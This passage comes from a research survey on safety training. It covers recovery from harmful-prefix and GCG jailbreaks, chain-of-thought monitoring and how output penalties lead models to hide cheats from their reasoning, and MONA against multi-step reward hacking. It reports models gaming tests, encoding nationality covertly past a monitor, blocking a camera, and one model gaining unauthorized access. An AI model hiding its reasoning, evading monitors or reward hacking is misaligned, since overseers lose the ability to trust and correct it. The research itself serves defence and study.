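Qi and colleagues filled this gap with what they call safety recovery examples. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer h and a refusal r. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse immediately. The other half, they put the first k tokens of the harmful answer into the response, with k anywhere from 1 to 100, and trained the model to refuse from there. A response might start with the first step of a recipe and then break off with "I cannot fulfill your request". The loss for such an example is

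$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

The training loss covers only the refusal, so the model reads the harmful tokens but does not learn to write them. To preserve the model's normal behavior, Qi and colleagues also trained it on ordinary instructions paired with the original model's answers.

In the earlier two-choice example, once the model complied only 2% of the time, reinforcement learning sent a signal of 0.00095 to the continuation. A recovery example starts after the model has complied and trains it on a harmless continuation. The model gives that continuation a 5% chance, so the signal is 0.95, a thousand times as large as the one from reinforcement learning. The loss also trains the model to refuse whether or not the response already counts as harmful, so the signal does not stop at the harm horizon.

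Qi and colleagues applied the method to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had already been through safety training. The table shows how often each attack produced a harmful answer:

| Attack | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Harmful opening of 10 tokens | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimized suffix (GCG), HEx-PHI requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
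| Optimized suffix (GCG), AdvBench requests | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Unusual sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The gain was smaller against optimized suffixes, which stay in the prompt throughout the response. The training examples also contained nothing like them.

This comparison alone does not prove that the position of the refusals mattered, since the model also received more safety training. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* provides the missing control by training two versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat on Qi and colleagues' safety data, one with refusals at the start of the response and the other with refusals after 50 harmful tokens. Given a 25-token harmful opening, the first model answered harmfully 75.3% of the time and the second 3.8%. The requests and refusals were the same, so this is strong causal evidence for the locality account. Extra practice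 at refusing from the start did little, if anything, for recovery later, which also bears on Young's prediction about spillover.

*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) trains a model to produce a special reset marker when its partial answer is unsafe, then start again. The software deletes everything up to the marker from the final output, but the abandoned text stays in the model's context, which may help it write a safer answer. Its answers after a reset were almost always safe. A service that displays text as the model writes it would still show users the unsafe part first.

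### A penalty for failing to recover

Young arrives at a similar remedy from theory. The proposal adds a recovery penalty to the usual objective:

$$\mu \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\left(1 - \pi_\theta(y_t \in R \mid x, y_{<t})\right)\right]$$

Here R is a set of tokens that signal a return to safety, such as "Sorry", and Q is a collection of harmful prefixes. The number μ sets the strength of the penalty, and γ, which is at most 1, can weaken it at later positions.

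Beyond the harm horizon, the harm score no longer provides any signal, so the optimum depends only on the recovery penalty and the KL penalty. If the base model produces a recovery token with probability p₀ after some prefix, the optimal probability is

$$p^* = \sigma\left(\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \beta\right), \qquad \beta = \mu\gamma^{t-1}$$

The logarithm is the log-odds of recovery, and the penalty simply adds β to it. Suppose the base model has a 5% chance of recovering, which is a log-odds of −2.94. A penalty of 3 raises this to 0.06, or a 51% chance. The KL divergence from the base model at that position is then

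$$\beta p^* - \log\left(1 - p_0 + p_0 e^{\beta}\right) \approx 1.54 - 0.67 = 0.87$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

With γ = 0.99, the penalty shrinks from 3 at the first token to 1.1 at the hundredth, where the chance of recovery would be only 14%. Setting γ to 1 would keep the penalty at full strength but add KL divergence from the base model at every position. Young therefore expects a trade-off with capability, since a model that moves further from its base may lose some fluency or knowledge. The required divergence also rises if the base model almost never recovers. Raising the chance of recovery from 0.01% to 50% takes a penalty of 9.2 and produces a KL divergence of 3.9 nats.

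These figures may overstate the KL divergence in ordinary use, because they count it in full at each harmful prefix. In the full objective, as in the two-choice example, changes after prefixes that the model rarely writes add little to the KL term. Capability is at risk mainly because the weights are shared, so learning to break off harmful answers may also disturb harmless ones. This effect was small in Qi and colleagues' experiment. On general instructions, a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 51.8% of the time before recovery training and 49.5% of the time after it.

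Recovery examples should be easier to learn from than the penalty that Young presents as a theoretical justification for them. The gradient of the penalty is proportional to p(1−p), where p is the current chance of recovery, so it nearly vanishes when recovery is rare. The signal from a recovery example is 1−p, which is 10,000 times as strong when p is 0.01%.

### Harmful text in new places

A model trained to recover from harmful openings might still fail when the harmful text appears elsewhere in the response. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* tests this by comparing two kinds of training. The first uses openings of 50 harmful tokens, as described above. The second inserts 50 harmful tokens into a refusal. For each example, it tries 32 random positions, picks the one where the current model most strongly favors a harmful continuation, and trains the model to refuse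 from there.

The table shows harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat when the supplied text was 25 or 100 tokens long:

| Training | Opening, 25 tokens (%) | Inserted, 25 tokens (%) | Opening, 100 tokens (%) | Inserted, 100 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On harmful openings | 3.8 | 18.4 | 20.9 | 34.3 |
| On inserted harmful text | 6.5 | 2.7 | 21.2 | 5.9 |

With 25 tokens, each model did better on the kind of attack it had trained against. Training on openings also removed about three-quarters of the failures on inserted text, which that model had not trained against. The model without recovery training failed more than 75% of the time on both tests. The paper's conclusion that training on openings transfers poorly to inserted text therefore seems too harsh.

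Training on inserted text transferred better than training on openings in Llama-2, but not in every model. After a 25-token opening, Gemma-2-9b-it gave harmful answers 13.8% of the time when trained on inserted text and 7.1% when trained on openings. Developers would probably need both kinds of example. Training on inserted text also selects the hardest of 32 positions, which training on openings does not, so some of the advantage of inserted text may come from harder examples rather than their position.

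The results for 100 tokens suggest another explanation for part of the difference. After training on inserted text, the model recovered much better from 100 harmful tokens inside a refusal than from 100 at the start of a response. During training, it learned to produce the original refusal again with part of that refusal already in its context. It may therefore have learned partly to resume an existing refusal, which doesn't help when the response starts harmfully.

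This training also lowered GCG's success rate from 34.5% to 2.5% on 200 HarmBench requests. The reduction is much larger than the one Qi and colleagues found, but they used different requests. The 34.5% rate is also for the original chat model, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the inserted text from that of additional safety training.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) tested recovery from longer harmful text. The researchers had a deliberately misaligned GPT model write harmful answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens, then gave language models the first part of each answer to continue. After 500 harmful tokens, the original Gemma-2-9b-it almost never refused, while a version with recovery training refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Recovery therefore extended well into the response but was far from reliable. The test may slightly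 understate recovery because it counted only recognizable refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens.

Later fine-tuning can also remove the ability to recover. In the same study, 50 updates on harmless instructions lowered the recovery-trained Gemma model's refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues had found that recovery training made Llama-2 more durable under harmless fine-tuning, so the result may depend on the model or the testing method. Developers need to measure recovery again after fine-tuning, even if the new data look harmless.

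In all these experiments, the harmful text came from outside the model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, argue that a fixed collection of such text covers too few of the mistakes a model makes itself. They studied reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. During reinforcement learning, a second model checks this reasoning and marks where it first becomes unsafe. The method saves the text up to that point and later has the model continue from it, rewarding it for reaching a safe answer. New mistakes replace old ones, so the examples stay current as the model changes. The researchers report better recovery than with training on fixed prefixes, especially against unfamiliar attacks.

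As the model improves, this approach has fewer mistakes to train on, and when no stored mistakes remain, training returns to ordinary prompts. That is reasonable if the aim is to correct the model's own errors. But an attacker can still supply a harmful prefix that the model would never write, so fixed examples remain useful.

### Moving further with ordinary preference data

Training can also change later tokens without recovery examples. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used DPO on ordinary pairs of a safe and an unsafe response, with no harmful openings followed by refusals. They changed the order of training. They first had the untrained model answer each prompt and measured whether its answer was more like the safe response or the unsafe one. Pairs where it was already close to the safe response counted as easy. They then trained in three stages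 from easy to hard, adding harder pairs gradually within each stage. After each stage, the newly trained model became the reference model for the next.

Changing the reference matters because DPO's updates become small once the model prefers the safe response much more strongly than the reference does. Kumar and colleagues set DPO's β to 0.1. At that setting, if the difference in log-probability between the two responses has grown by 30 relative to the reference, the weight on that pair is σ(−3), or about 0.05. When the current model becomes the reference, this growth resets to zero and the weight returns to 0.5, so training on similar pairs can keep moving the model away from where it began.

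To see how deep the change went, Kumar and colleagues measured suppression, the drop in the log-probability of each token in an unsafe response:

$$\delta(t) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{tuned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

They averaged this over 200 unsafe responses. At positions 20 to 100, suppression was 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after staged training. The probability of a typical token therefore fell by a factor of about 27 after standard DPO and about 8,000 after staged training.

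Staged training also improved recovery. When models were given the start of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful responses fell from 41.6% to 29.1% in Llama-3-8B, from 60.0% to 23.5% in Qwen3-8B, and from 34.2% to 15.3% in Yi-1.5-9B. In Qwen3-8B, the rate was 43.0% using only the stages with new references and 44.6% using only the gradual ordering, so both parts contributed.

These results support the earlier point that better optimization can deepen safety without a new objective. But staged training apparently moved the model further at every position, including the start, and did not shift the signal towards later tokens in particular. Suppression over the whole response was about three times as large as with standard DPO, a slightly larger increase than at positions 20 to 100.

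As with KL divergence, high suppression does not guarantee recovery, because the model may still write a different harmful answer. After standard DPO, each later token of the unsafe response was typically 27 times less likely than before, yet the models still produced harmful continuations in 34% to 60% of tests.

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the improvement extended to kinds of harm that were rare in the training data. Staged training lowered harmful answers from 29.7% to 7.5% for rare kinds and from 16.5% to 4.4% for common kinds. Both reductions were about three-quarters, so the benefit did not depend much on how often the model had seen that kind of harm. All these models started with their built-in refusals removed. Models that kept their original safety training had less room to improve, and their gains were small.

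### Regular safety checks from pretraining onwards

Safety reflection, which Li and colleagues tested in their artificial world of drugs, gives the model repeated chances to stop. They also tried it on real text by pretraining a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. After each passage of up to roughly 100 words, they inserted a small safety classifier's verdict, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category. An end-of-text marker followed every unsafe verdict, so the model learned to stop there. They then fine-tuned the model on answers in the same format.

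The model therefore makes a new decision after every passage, and each decision can change whether the rest of the response is harmful. In Young's terms, the format creates harm information late in the text. An attacker who supplies a harmful opening bypasses only the first decision. The resulting model resisted supplied openings and GCG better than a model with ordinary pretraining and safety fine-tuning.

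Li and colleagues also tested whether the reflections had to start in pretraining. When they added reflections only during fine-tuning, the model recognized 80.4% of unsafe responses, compared with 91.2% when pretraining included them too. Including them in pretraining also led to more false alarms. About 5% of the responses that model flagged were safe, compared with about 2% for the model that had reflections only in fine-tuning. Harmful fine-tuning quickly erased the habit of reflecting when the model had learned it only late in training.

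Even the version that started in pretraining was durable only while the developer controlled how others used the model. Li and colleagues mixed about 30 of the original fine-tuning examples into each user's data and made every response begin with the marker that opens a verdict. With both measures, the model gave harmful answers to 7% of requests after harmful fine-tuning and to none after harmless fine-tuning. Without them, the rates rose to 79.5% and 20.8%. A company that offers fine-tuning through its own service could enforce the measures, but someone who downloads the weights could omit them.

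Labeling an entire pretraining corpus is also expensive. Li and colleagues suggest that adding reflections only to its later part might keep much of the benefit. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) similarly adds safety documents and reasoning between pretraining and fine-tuning, which lowered attack success in several model families. After fine-tuning, attacks succeeded less often when each model had generated its own material than when the material came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model. Developers may therefore not need an expensive outside model to produce the data.

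### Recognizing harm without acting on it

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found evidence in models from six families that a model that continues a harmful answer does so despite detecting the harm, not because it fails to detect it. Their method intervenes while the model is generating text and does not change its weights.

Every chatbot response follows a few markers that indicate the start of the assistant's turn. The researchers inserted these markers again in the middle of a harmful response and let the model write up to 20 more tokens. After 500 harmful tokens, Gemma-2-9b-it refused 79% to 94% of the time with the markers, depending on the benchmark, and at most 1.3% of the time without them. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 harmful tokens without the markers, but more than 95% of the time with them, even after 500.

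The locality account's explanation is that safety training has taught the model to decide whether to refuse just after these markers. Inserting them again creates a new opening where that training applies, and the model can now read the harmful text as well as the request. Like *ShallowDefend*, the method makes better use of the few positions that control refusal rather than making safety training deeper.

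Zhang, Estornell and colleagues then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell harmful conversations from harmless ones using the model's internal activity at the inserted markers. It was right more than 99.5% of the time on held-out conversations across the models tested. It also caught nearly every harmful response up to 2,500 tokens long. The same kind of probe did worse on the last token of the response, so the markers seem to gather information that is harder to read elsewhere.

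In the DeepSeek model tested, the markers often failed to produce a refusal, yet the probe detected the harm almost every time. A probe can find information that the model never uses, so this alone would not show that the model "knows" its answer is harmful. The refusals in the other models are stronger evidence, because those models responded to the information without extra training.

The probe also survived fine-tuning much better than recovery training did. After 1,000 updates on harmless instructions, it still detected more than 99% of responses that began with 100 harmful tokens. After harmful fine-tuning, it detected about 90% in Gemma-2. Fine-tuning evidently changed how the model used information about harmfulness more than it changed the information itself. This fits the earlier evidence that models learn to recognize harmful requests largely during pretraining.

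Checking a response this way takes about 25 milliseconds and a few megabytes of memory per check because it reuses the model's existing computations, whereas a separate safety model takes nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes for a 10,000-token response. But a few harmful tokens can appear before a check stops the response, and someone running an open model can switch the checks off. Training the model to recover has the advantage of putting the protection in the weights, though later fine-tuning can weaken it.

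### Refusing harmless requests

A model that learns to break off harmful answers may also break off harmless ones. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that recovery training made Llama-2 refuse harmless requests more often. But it made no clear difference in Gemma-2-9b-it on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The model refused 14.0% of them before recovery training and 12.8% after. Their probe wrongly flagged only 0.4% of the questions. Kumar and colleagues' staged training also left refusals on XSTest at or near zero, though their models had no refusals at the start for training to exaggerate.

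One way to limit the problem is to train models to recover from both unsafe reasoning and needless refusal. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models harmful requests with unsafe reasoning already started, and harmless requests with reasoning that was leading to a refusal. They rewarded the model only if it overcame the bad start, and applied the training signal only to the tokens it wrote itself.

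Safety scores rose by an average of 12.3% on direct harmful requests and 21.0% on requests with a disguised purpose, compared with the same reinforcement learning without supplied reasoning. Helpfulness on harmless requests rose by 7.8%, and mathematics performance held up. The gains also appeared on ordinary prompts with no supplied reasoning. A model could in principle earn these rewards by always contradicting the reasoning it was given, but that would not explain the gains on ordinary prompts.

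## Reasoning models and rewards kept away from part of the process

Developers read a reasoning model's chain of thought, the text it writes before its answer, for signs that the model is cheating or planning something harmful. Those signs disappear if training has taught the model to make its reasoning look innocent, so some developers try to reward only the answer. They withhold the training signal from the reasoning on purpose, to keep it as it was, whereas in safety training the signal was missing by accident and bad behavior stayed in place.

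### What "not training on the reasoning" means

The phrase usually means that the grader can't read the reasoning, but the reasoning still receives a training signal. Write z for the reasoning, a for the answer and R(a) for the reward. The gradient of the expected reward has two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[R(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\right]}_{\text{reasoning}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[R(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, z)\right]}_{\text{answer}}$$

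The first part makes reasoning more likely if that reasoning tends to lead to high-scoring answers. Young's zero-gradient theorem does not apply to the reasoning, because the theorem covers only tokens that come after the reward is determined, and the reasoning comes before.

Suppose that a model cheats on a task and mentions the cheat in its reasoning 80% of the time. After such reasoning, its answer also mentions the cheat 60% of the time, and otherwise only 10% of the time. A grader that sees only the answer gives a penalty of 1 whenever the answer mentions the cheat. The signal on the logit for mentioning it in the reasoning is then

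$$0.8 \times 0.2 \times (0.6 - 0.1) = 0.08$$

The signal on the answer that follows such reasoning is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.192. So the penalty pushes the model to leave the cheat out of its reasoning more than two-fifths as strongly as it changes the answer.

Developers could remove this push by masking the reasoning tokens, which deletes the first part of the gradient. But the model would no longer learn directly which lines of thought lead to correct answers, which is the main purpose of training a reasoning model this way.

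Even with masking, training on the answer could change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Suppose that training on the answer alone cuts mentions of the cheat in the answer from 60% to 2%, and that the log-odds of a mention in the reasoning move 0.3 times as far. Mentions in the reasoning would then fall from 80% to 52%, even though the reasoning tokens received no training signal.

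Training can change even reasoning that hardly affects the reward. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B-Base with rewards only for a correct answer and the right format. The model began checking its work more often, both before and after the correct answer first appeared in its text. The later checks can seldom improve the result, so on average they should receive little useful signal. The model probably learned a general habit of checking, although a late check may occasionally stop it from switching to a wrong answer.

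### When the grader sees only the answer

Penalizing what a model says in its answer can also make it leave information out of its reasoning. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025) trained language models in toy environments that allowed cheating. When the researchers penalized a model for mentioning the cheat in its output, its reasoning stopped mentioning it too, even though that information was relevant to completing the task.

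Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher, commented that the cheat was easy and probably needed little or no reasoning. Training on a single task could also teach the model shortcuts that work only on that task. A complicated cheat may be harder to leave out of the written reasoning if the model has to work it out there.

Later experiments with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B addressed the second concern. The models answered multiple-choice questions that came with leaked information, such as a grader's scores or the user's belief. They earned a reward for following the leak, although their instructions said to ignore it. In some runs, a second model penalized them if they admitted this in the summary written after the reasoning. The models learned to follow the leaks without mentioning them in their reasoning, and this behavior carried over to a type of task left out of training and to questions about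 medical beliefs. However, the published graphs show the clearest of four runs, and none of the tasks required written reasoning.

In a November 2025 paper, Drori and colleagues named two ways the pressure can spread. In parametric spillover, a model that learns to write innocent-looking answers may also write innocent-looking reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Conditional spillover occurs through the text itself. Innocent-looking reasoning makes an innocent-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both. In the earlier example, the fall from 80% to 52% is parametric and the signal of 0.08 is conditional.

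Each route has its own remedy. "Reward targeting" blocks the conditional route by applying the output penalty only to the answer tokens, while the task reward still trains the reasoning. "Mind and face" training uses separate models for the reasoning and the answer, so they share no weights. Drori and colleagues reported that their remedies gave a better balance of task performance and readable reasoning than ordinary training. Either remedy alone leaves the other route open, and running two models takes more computing resources.

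### What developers have disclosed

Anthropic wrote in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that it does not train against monitors that read a model's reasoning or internal activity, but it listed two exceptions. Filters with access to reasoning had selected some of the supervised training data, which came from earlier models' transcripts. A technical error had also given reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, which covered computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and mathematics environments. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

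Anthropic did not know whether the error had changed how Mythos Preview reasons. It found that replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase did not reduce its performance on mathematics problems. This is evidence against a hidden code in the wording, at least in mathematics, but the model may still leave things out of its reasoning.

The report also describes a slower route, through training data. Anthropic trains new models partly on transcripts from earlier models, which learned from still earlier ones. Some of the first models in that line had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning, so later models can inherit the habit even without the reward that produced it.

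*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, adds two incidents. In one, a separate error exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to graders in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. In the other, graders could see Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided to avoid this. Redwood suggests testing for such errors by changing only the reasoning in a sample of transcripts and checking whether the reward changes.

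That test would detect a grader that reads the reasoning, but it would miss both of Drori and colleagues' routes, since neither requires the grader to see the reasoning. This matters because Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that the accidents are not the main reason Claude models reveal less of their thinking than OpenAI's models do. He suspects the main reason is ordinary training on outputs, because Claude does not distinguish strongly between its reasoning and its output and sometimes thinks in its output. He gives no experiment to test this guess.

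The critique praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training, but OpenAI later disclosed errors of its own. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, graders had access to the reasoning in part of the training of several recent OpenAI models. OpenAI found this by building an automatic detector and applying it to past training runs.

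OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and includes incriminating information less often. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden inside ordinary text. It calls preserving readable reasoning a core goal but does not explain the decline, which could come from spillover, greater general ability or something else.

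### Training with the reasoning switched off

Some models can answer with or without a separate reasoning stage. In the Qwen3 models, the software switches reasoning off by inserting an empty reasoning block before the answer. Both modes use the same weights, so training in one can draw on the other.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics with the reasoning switched off. They then tested them on 90 competition problems in the same mode. For the largest model, Qwen3-8B, the results were:

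| | Reasoning off, before training | Reasoning off, after training | Reasoning on, original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 17 | 43 | 74 |
| Average length (tokens) | 2,700 | 7,200 | 16,000–18,000 |
| Words such as "wait" per response | 1.3 | 13.0 | 120–130 |

The last two entries in the right-hand column are ranges across all three model sizes. The trained model had begun to reason inside its answers. Its internal activity had also moved 56% of the way toward the original model's reasoning mode, measured along the direction that separates the two modes. It had shifted by a similar amount in other directions, so the training did more than switch the reasoning back on.

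To test whether this shift caused the gain, Zhu and colleagues found the eight directions at each layer that best separate the two modes. When they reset the trained model's activity along those directions to the original model's values, 75% of the improvement disappeared. They also multiplied the weight change from training by various factors. Accuracy rose as high as 72%, still below the original model's 74% with reasoning on. When they tripled the change, 51% of responses contained the marker that closes a reasoning block, although no block was open and the reward did not depend on the marker. The original model never wrote that marker in 1,260 responses with reasoning off.

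Rewarding only the answer largely taught the model to reproduce, with reasoning off, behavior it already had in its reasoning mode. A model can therefore still learn reasoning behavior when training leaves out the reasoning stage. All the trained models ran with reasoning off, so the experiment does not show how training affected the reasoning mode.

### How few tokens carry the gain

As described earlier, *Sparse but Critical* found that reinforcement learning for reasoning barely changes most next-token predictions. The study used two training algorithms, DAPO and the more conservative SimpleRL. Its token-swapping experiment shows how many tokens account for the performance gain.

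While one model wrote a solution, the researchers let the other choose the token wherever the two disagreed strongly, up to a fixed number of times. The first model then finished alone. The table gives the average number of tokens that actually changed, and the accuracy before and after, on two years of the AIME mathematics competition:

| Training and test | Trained model's tokens put into the base model's solutions | Accuracy (%) | Base model's tokens put into the trained model's solutions | Accuracy (%) |
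|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, 2024 | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2 to over 25 | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5 to under 8.3 |
| SimpleRL, 2025 | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3 to over 14 | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7 to under 4 |
| DAPO, 2024 | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2 to over 44 | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8 to under 8.5 |
| DAPO, 2025 | 230 (6.5%) | 5 to over 33 | 181 (9.9%) | 32 to under 4.5 |

Swapping a few percent of the tokens is therefore enough to produce essentially the whole gain. The base model can generate the rest if something else chooses those few tokens. However, the experiment used the trained model to find where to make the swaps. Because the number of swaps was limited, they fell on the earliest disagreements between the two models, so the experiment did not test disagreements near the end.

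Most of the changes were among tokens that were already likely in the base model. Where the two models differed strongly, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time with DAPO and more than 90% with SimpleRL. With DAPO, only about 5% of these top tokens had a probability below 1% in the base model. *Sparse but Critical* notes that these rare cases may still matter for the gain.

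As in refusal training, the base model could produce most of the tuned model's behavior once someone supplied a few decisive tokens. But a refusal needs perhaps five words at the opening, while a mathematics solution needs between 13 and 280 tokens spread over a much longer text. Young's gradient formula can account for both if correctness replaces harm as the score. A token receives signal to the extent that it changes the expected score, and many tokens in a solution can change it. This explanation still needs a direct test, because *Sparse but Critical* measured how far the models' predictions differed, not how much each token changed the chance of a correct answer.

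The other tokens, and most of the weights, may still have received a training signal. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared stored weights before and after training in a range of models. Reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of them unchanged, compared with less than 19% for SFT. Much of this apparent sparsity came from rounding. The usual 16-bit format cannot store very small changes, so a weight can stay the same even when its gradient is not zero. Raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity, although reinforcement learning did consistently favor certain regions of the network.

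### Keeping later rewards away from earlier actions

In the examples so far, developers wanted to reward the end of the process without affecting the beginning. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", presents a method that directly blocks rewards for later actions from influencing earlier ones. It applies to AI agents that take several actions in a row, where one action may be a whole reply.

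The danger they have in mind is multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a plan that its developers would not want and that needs at least two actions to work. Ordinary reinforcement learning can find such plans because it trains each action on its own reward and on all the rewards that follow. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's advance judgment of how useful the action will be:

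$$\text{ordinary: } r_i + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{j-i} r_j\right] \qquad \text{MONA: } r_i + r_i^A$$

Here r_i is the immediate reward for action i, γ is a discount on later rewards, and r_i^A is the overseer's approval. The overseer may base this approval on predicted consequences, but it must not depend on what actually happens next.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer rates thorough tests 0.95 for quality and trivial tests 0.9, but the program then scores 0.6 with the thorough tests and 1 with the trivial ones. Ordinary training with no discount adds the two rewards, so it favors the trivial tests, 1.9 to 1.55. MONA uses only the overseer's rating to train the test-writing step, so it favors the thorough tests. MONA depends on the overseer's judgment and would have favored the trivial tests if the overseer had rated them higher.

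Farquhar and colleagues ran a real version of this with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The agent wrote tests and then a program, and its reward for the program depended on passing those tests. A language model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training led the agent to write simple tests and then poor programs that passed them. Under MONA, the agent earned less reward during training but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. The result held across ten runs of each method. The setting is less natural because the prompt told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve.

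In their second environment, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent soon avoided the penalty but learned to signal nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more favorably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not. MONA reached about the best score possible without knowing nationality.

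The third environment was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and collected the reward for both boxes, but the MONA agent did not. Letting the agent plan over more actions made the hack more common, but also helped it complete the task when the approval was inaccurate.

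How the overseer forms its approval is crucial. In one version of the loan test, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and used that decision as approval for the rewritten text. This brought later outcomes back into the training signal. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the fixed copy responded to it.

MONA makes it hard for an agent to learn a good plan that its overseer would not recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks developers could still usually detect. MONA also does not prevent hacks that need only one action, such as writing a program that hard-codes the expected test answers.

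Anthropic took a related precaution with Mythos Preview. After the model showed behavior such as gaining unauthorized access during early internal use, Anthropic added training environments that penalize such behavior. These environments give no reward for completing the task, because that reward could have encouraged the model to do the same things more covertly.

### Whether the unrewarded part stays the same

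In MONA's two language-model environments, the same weights produced both actions, so training on the second could have changed the first through parametric spillover. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA only removes the incentive for multi-step hacks and cannot guarantee that none will appear. In their tests, none appeared as long as approval did not depend on later outcomes. By contrast, spillover did remove mentions of cheating from models' reasoning.

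The difference may depend on whether both parts of the process need the same change. Omitting a cheat requires much the same change in the reasoning as in the answer, just as a richer color requires a similar adjustment at every denoising step. A hidden signal about nationality requires two different skills that fit together, writing the signal and reading it, and a change learned for reading it is unlikely to produce the writing skill by chance. No experiment has compared the two cases in one setting.

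Part of the process can therefore change even when a reward is withheld from it. If a later reward still trains the earlier text, it will shape that text whether or not the grader reads it. Keeping later rewards from training earlier text, as MONA does, can prevent plans that depend on those rewards, but a simple habit can still spread through the shared weights. A developer who relies on readable reasoning has to test it again after training, even if the reward never depended on it directly.
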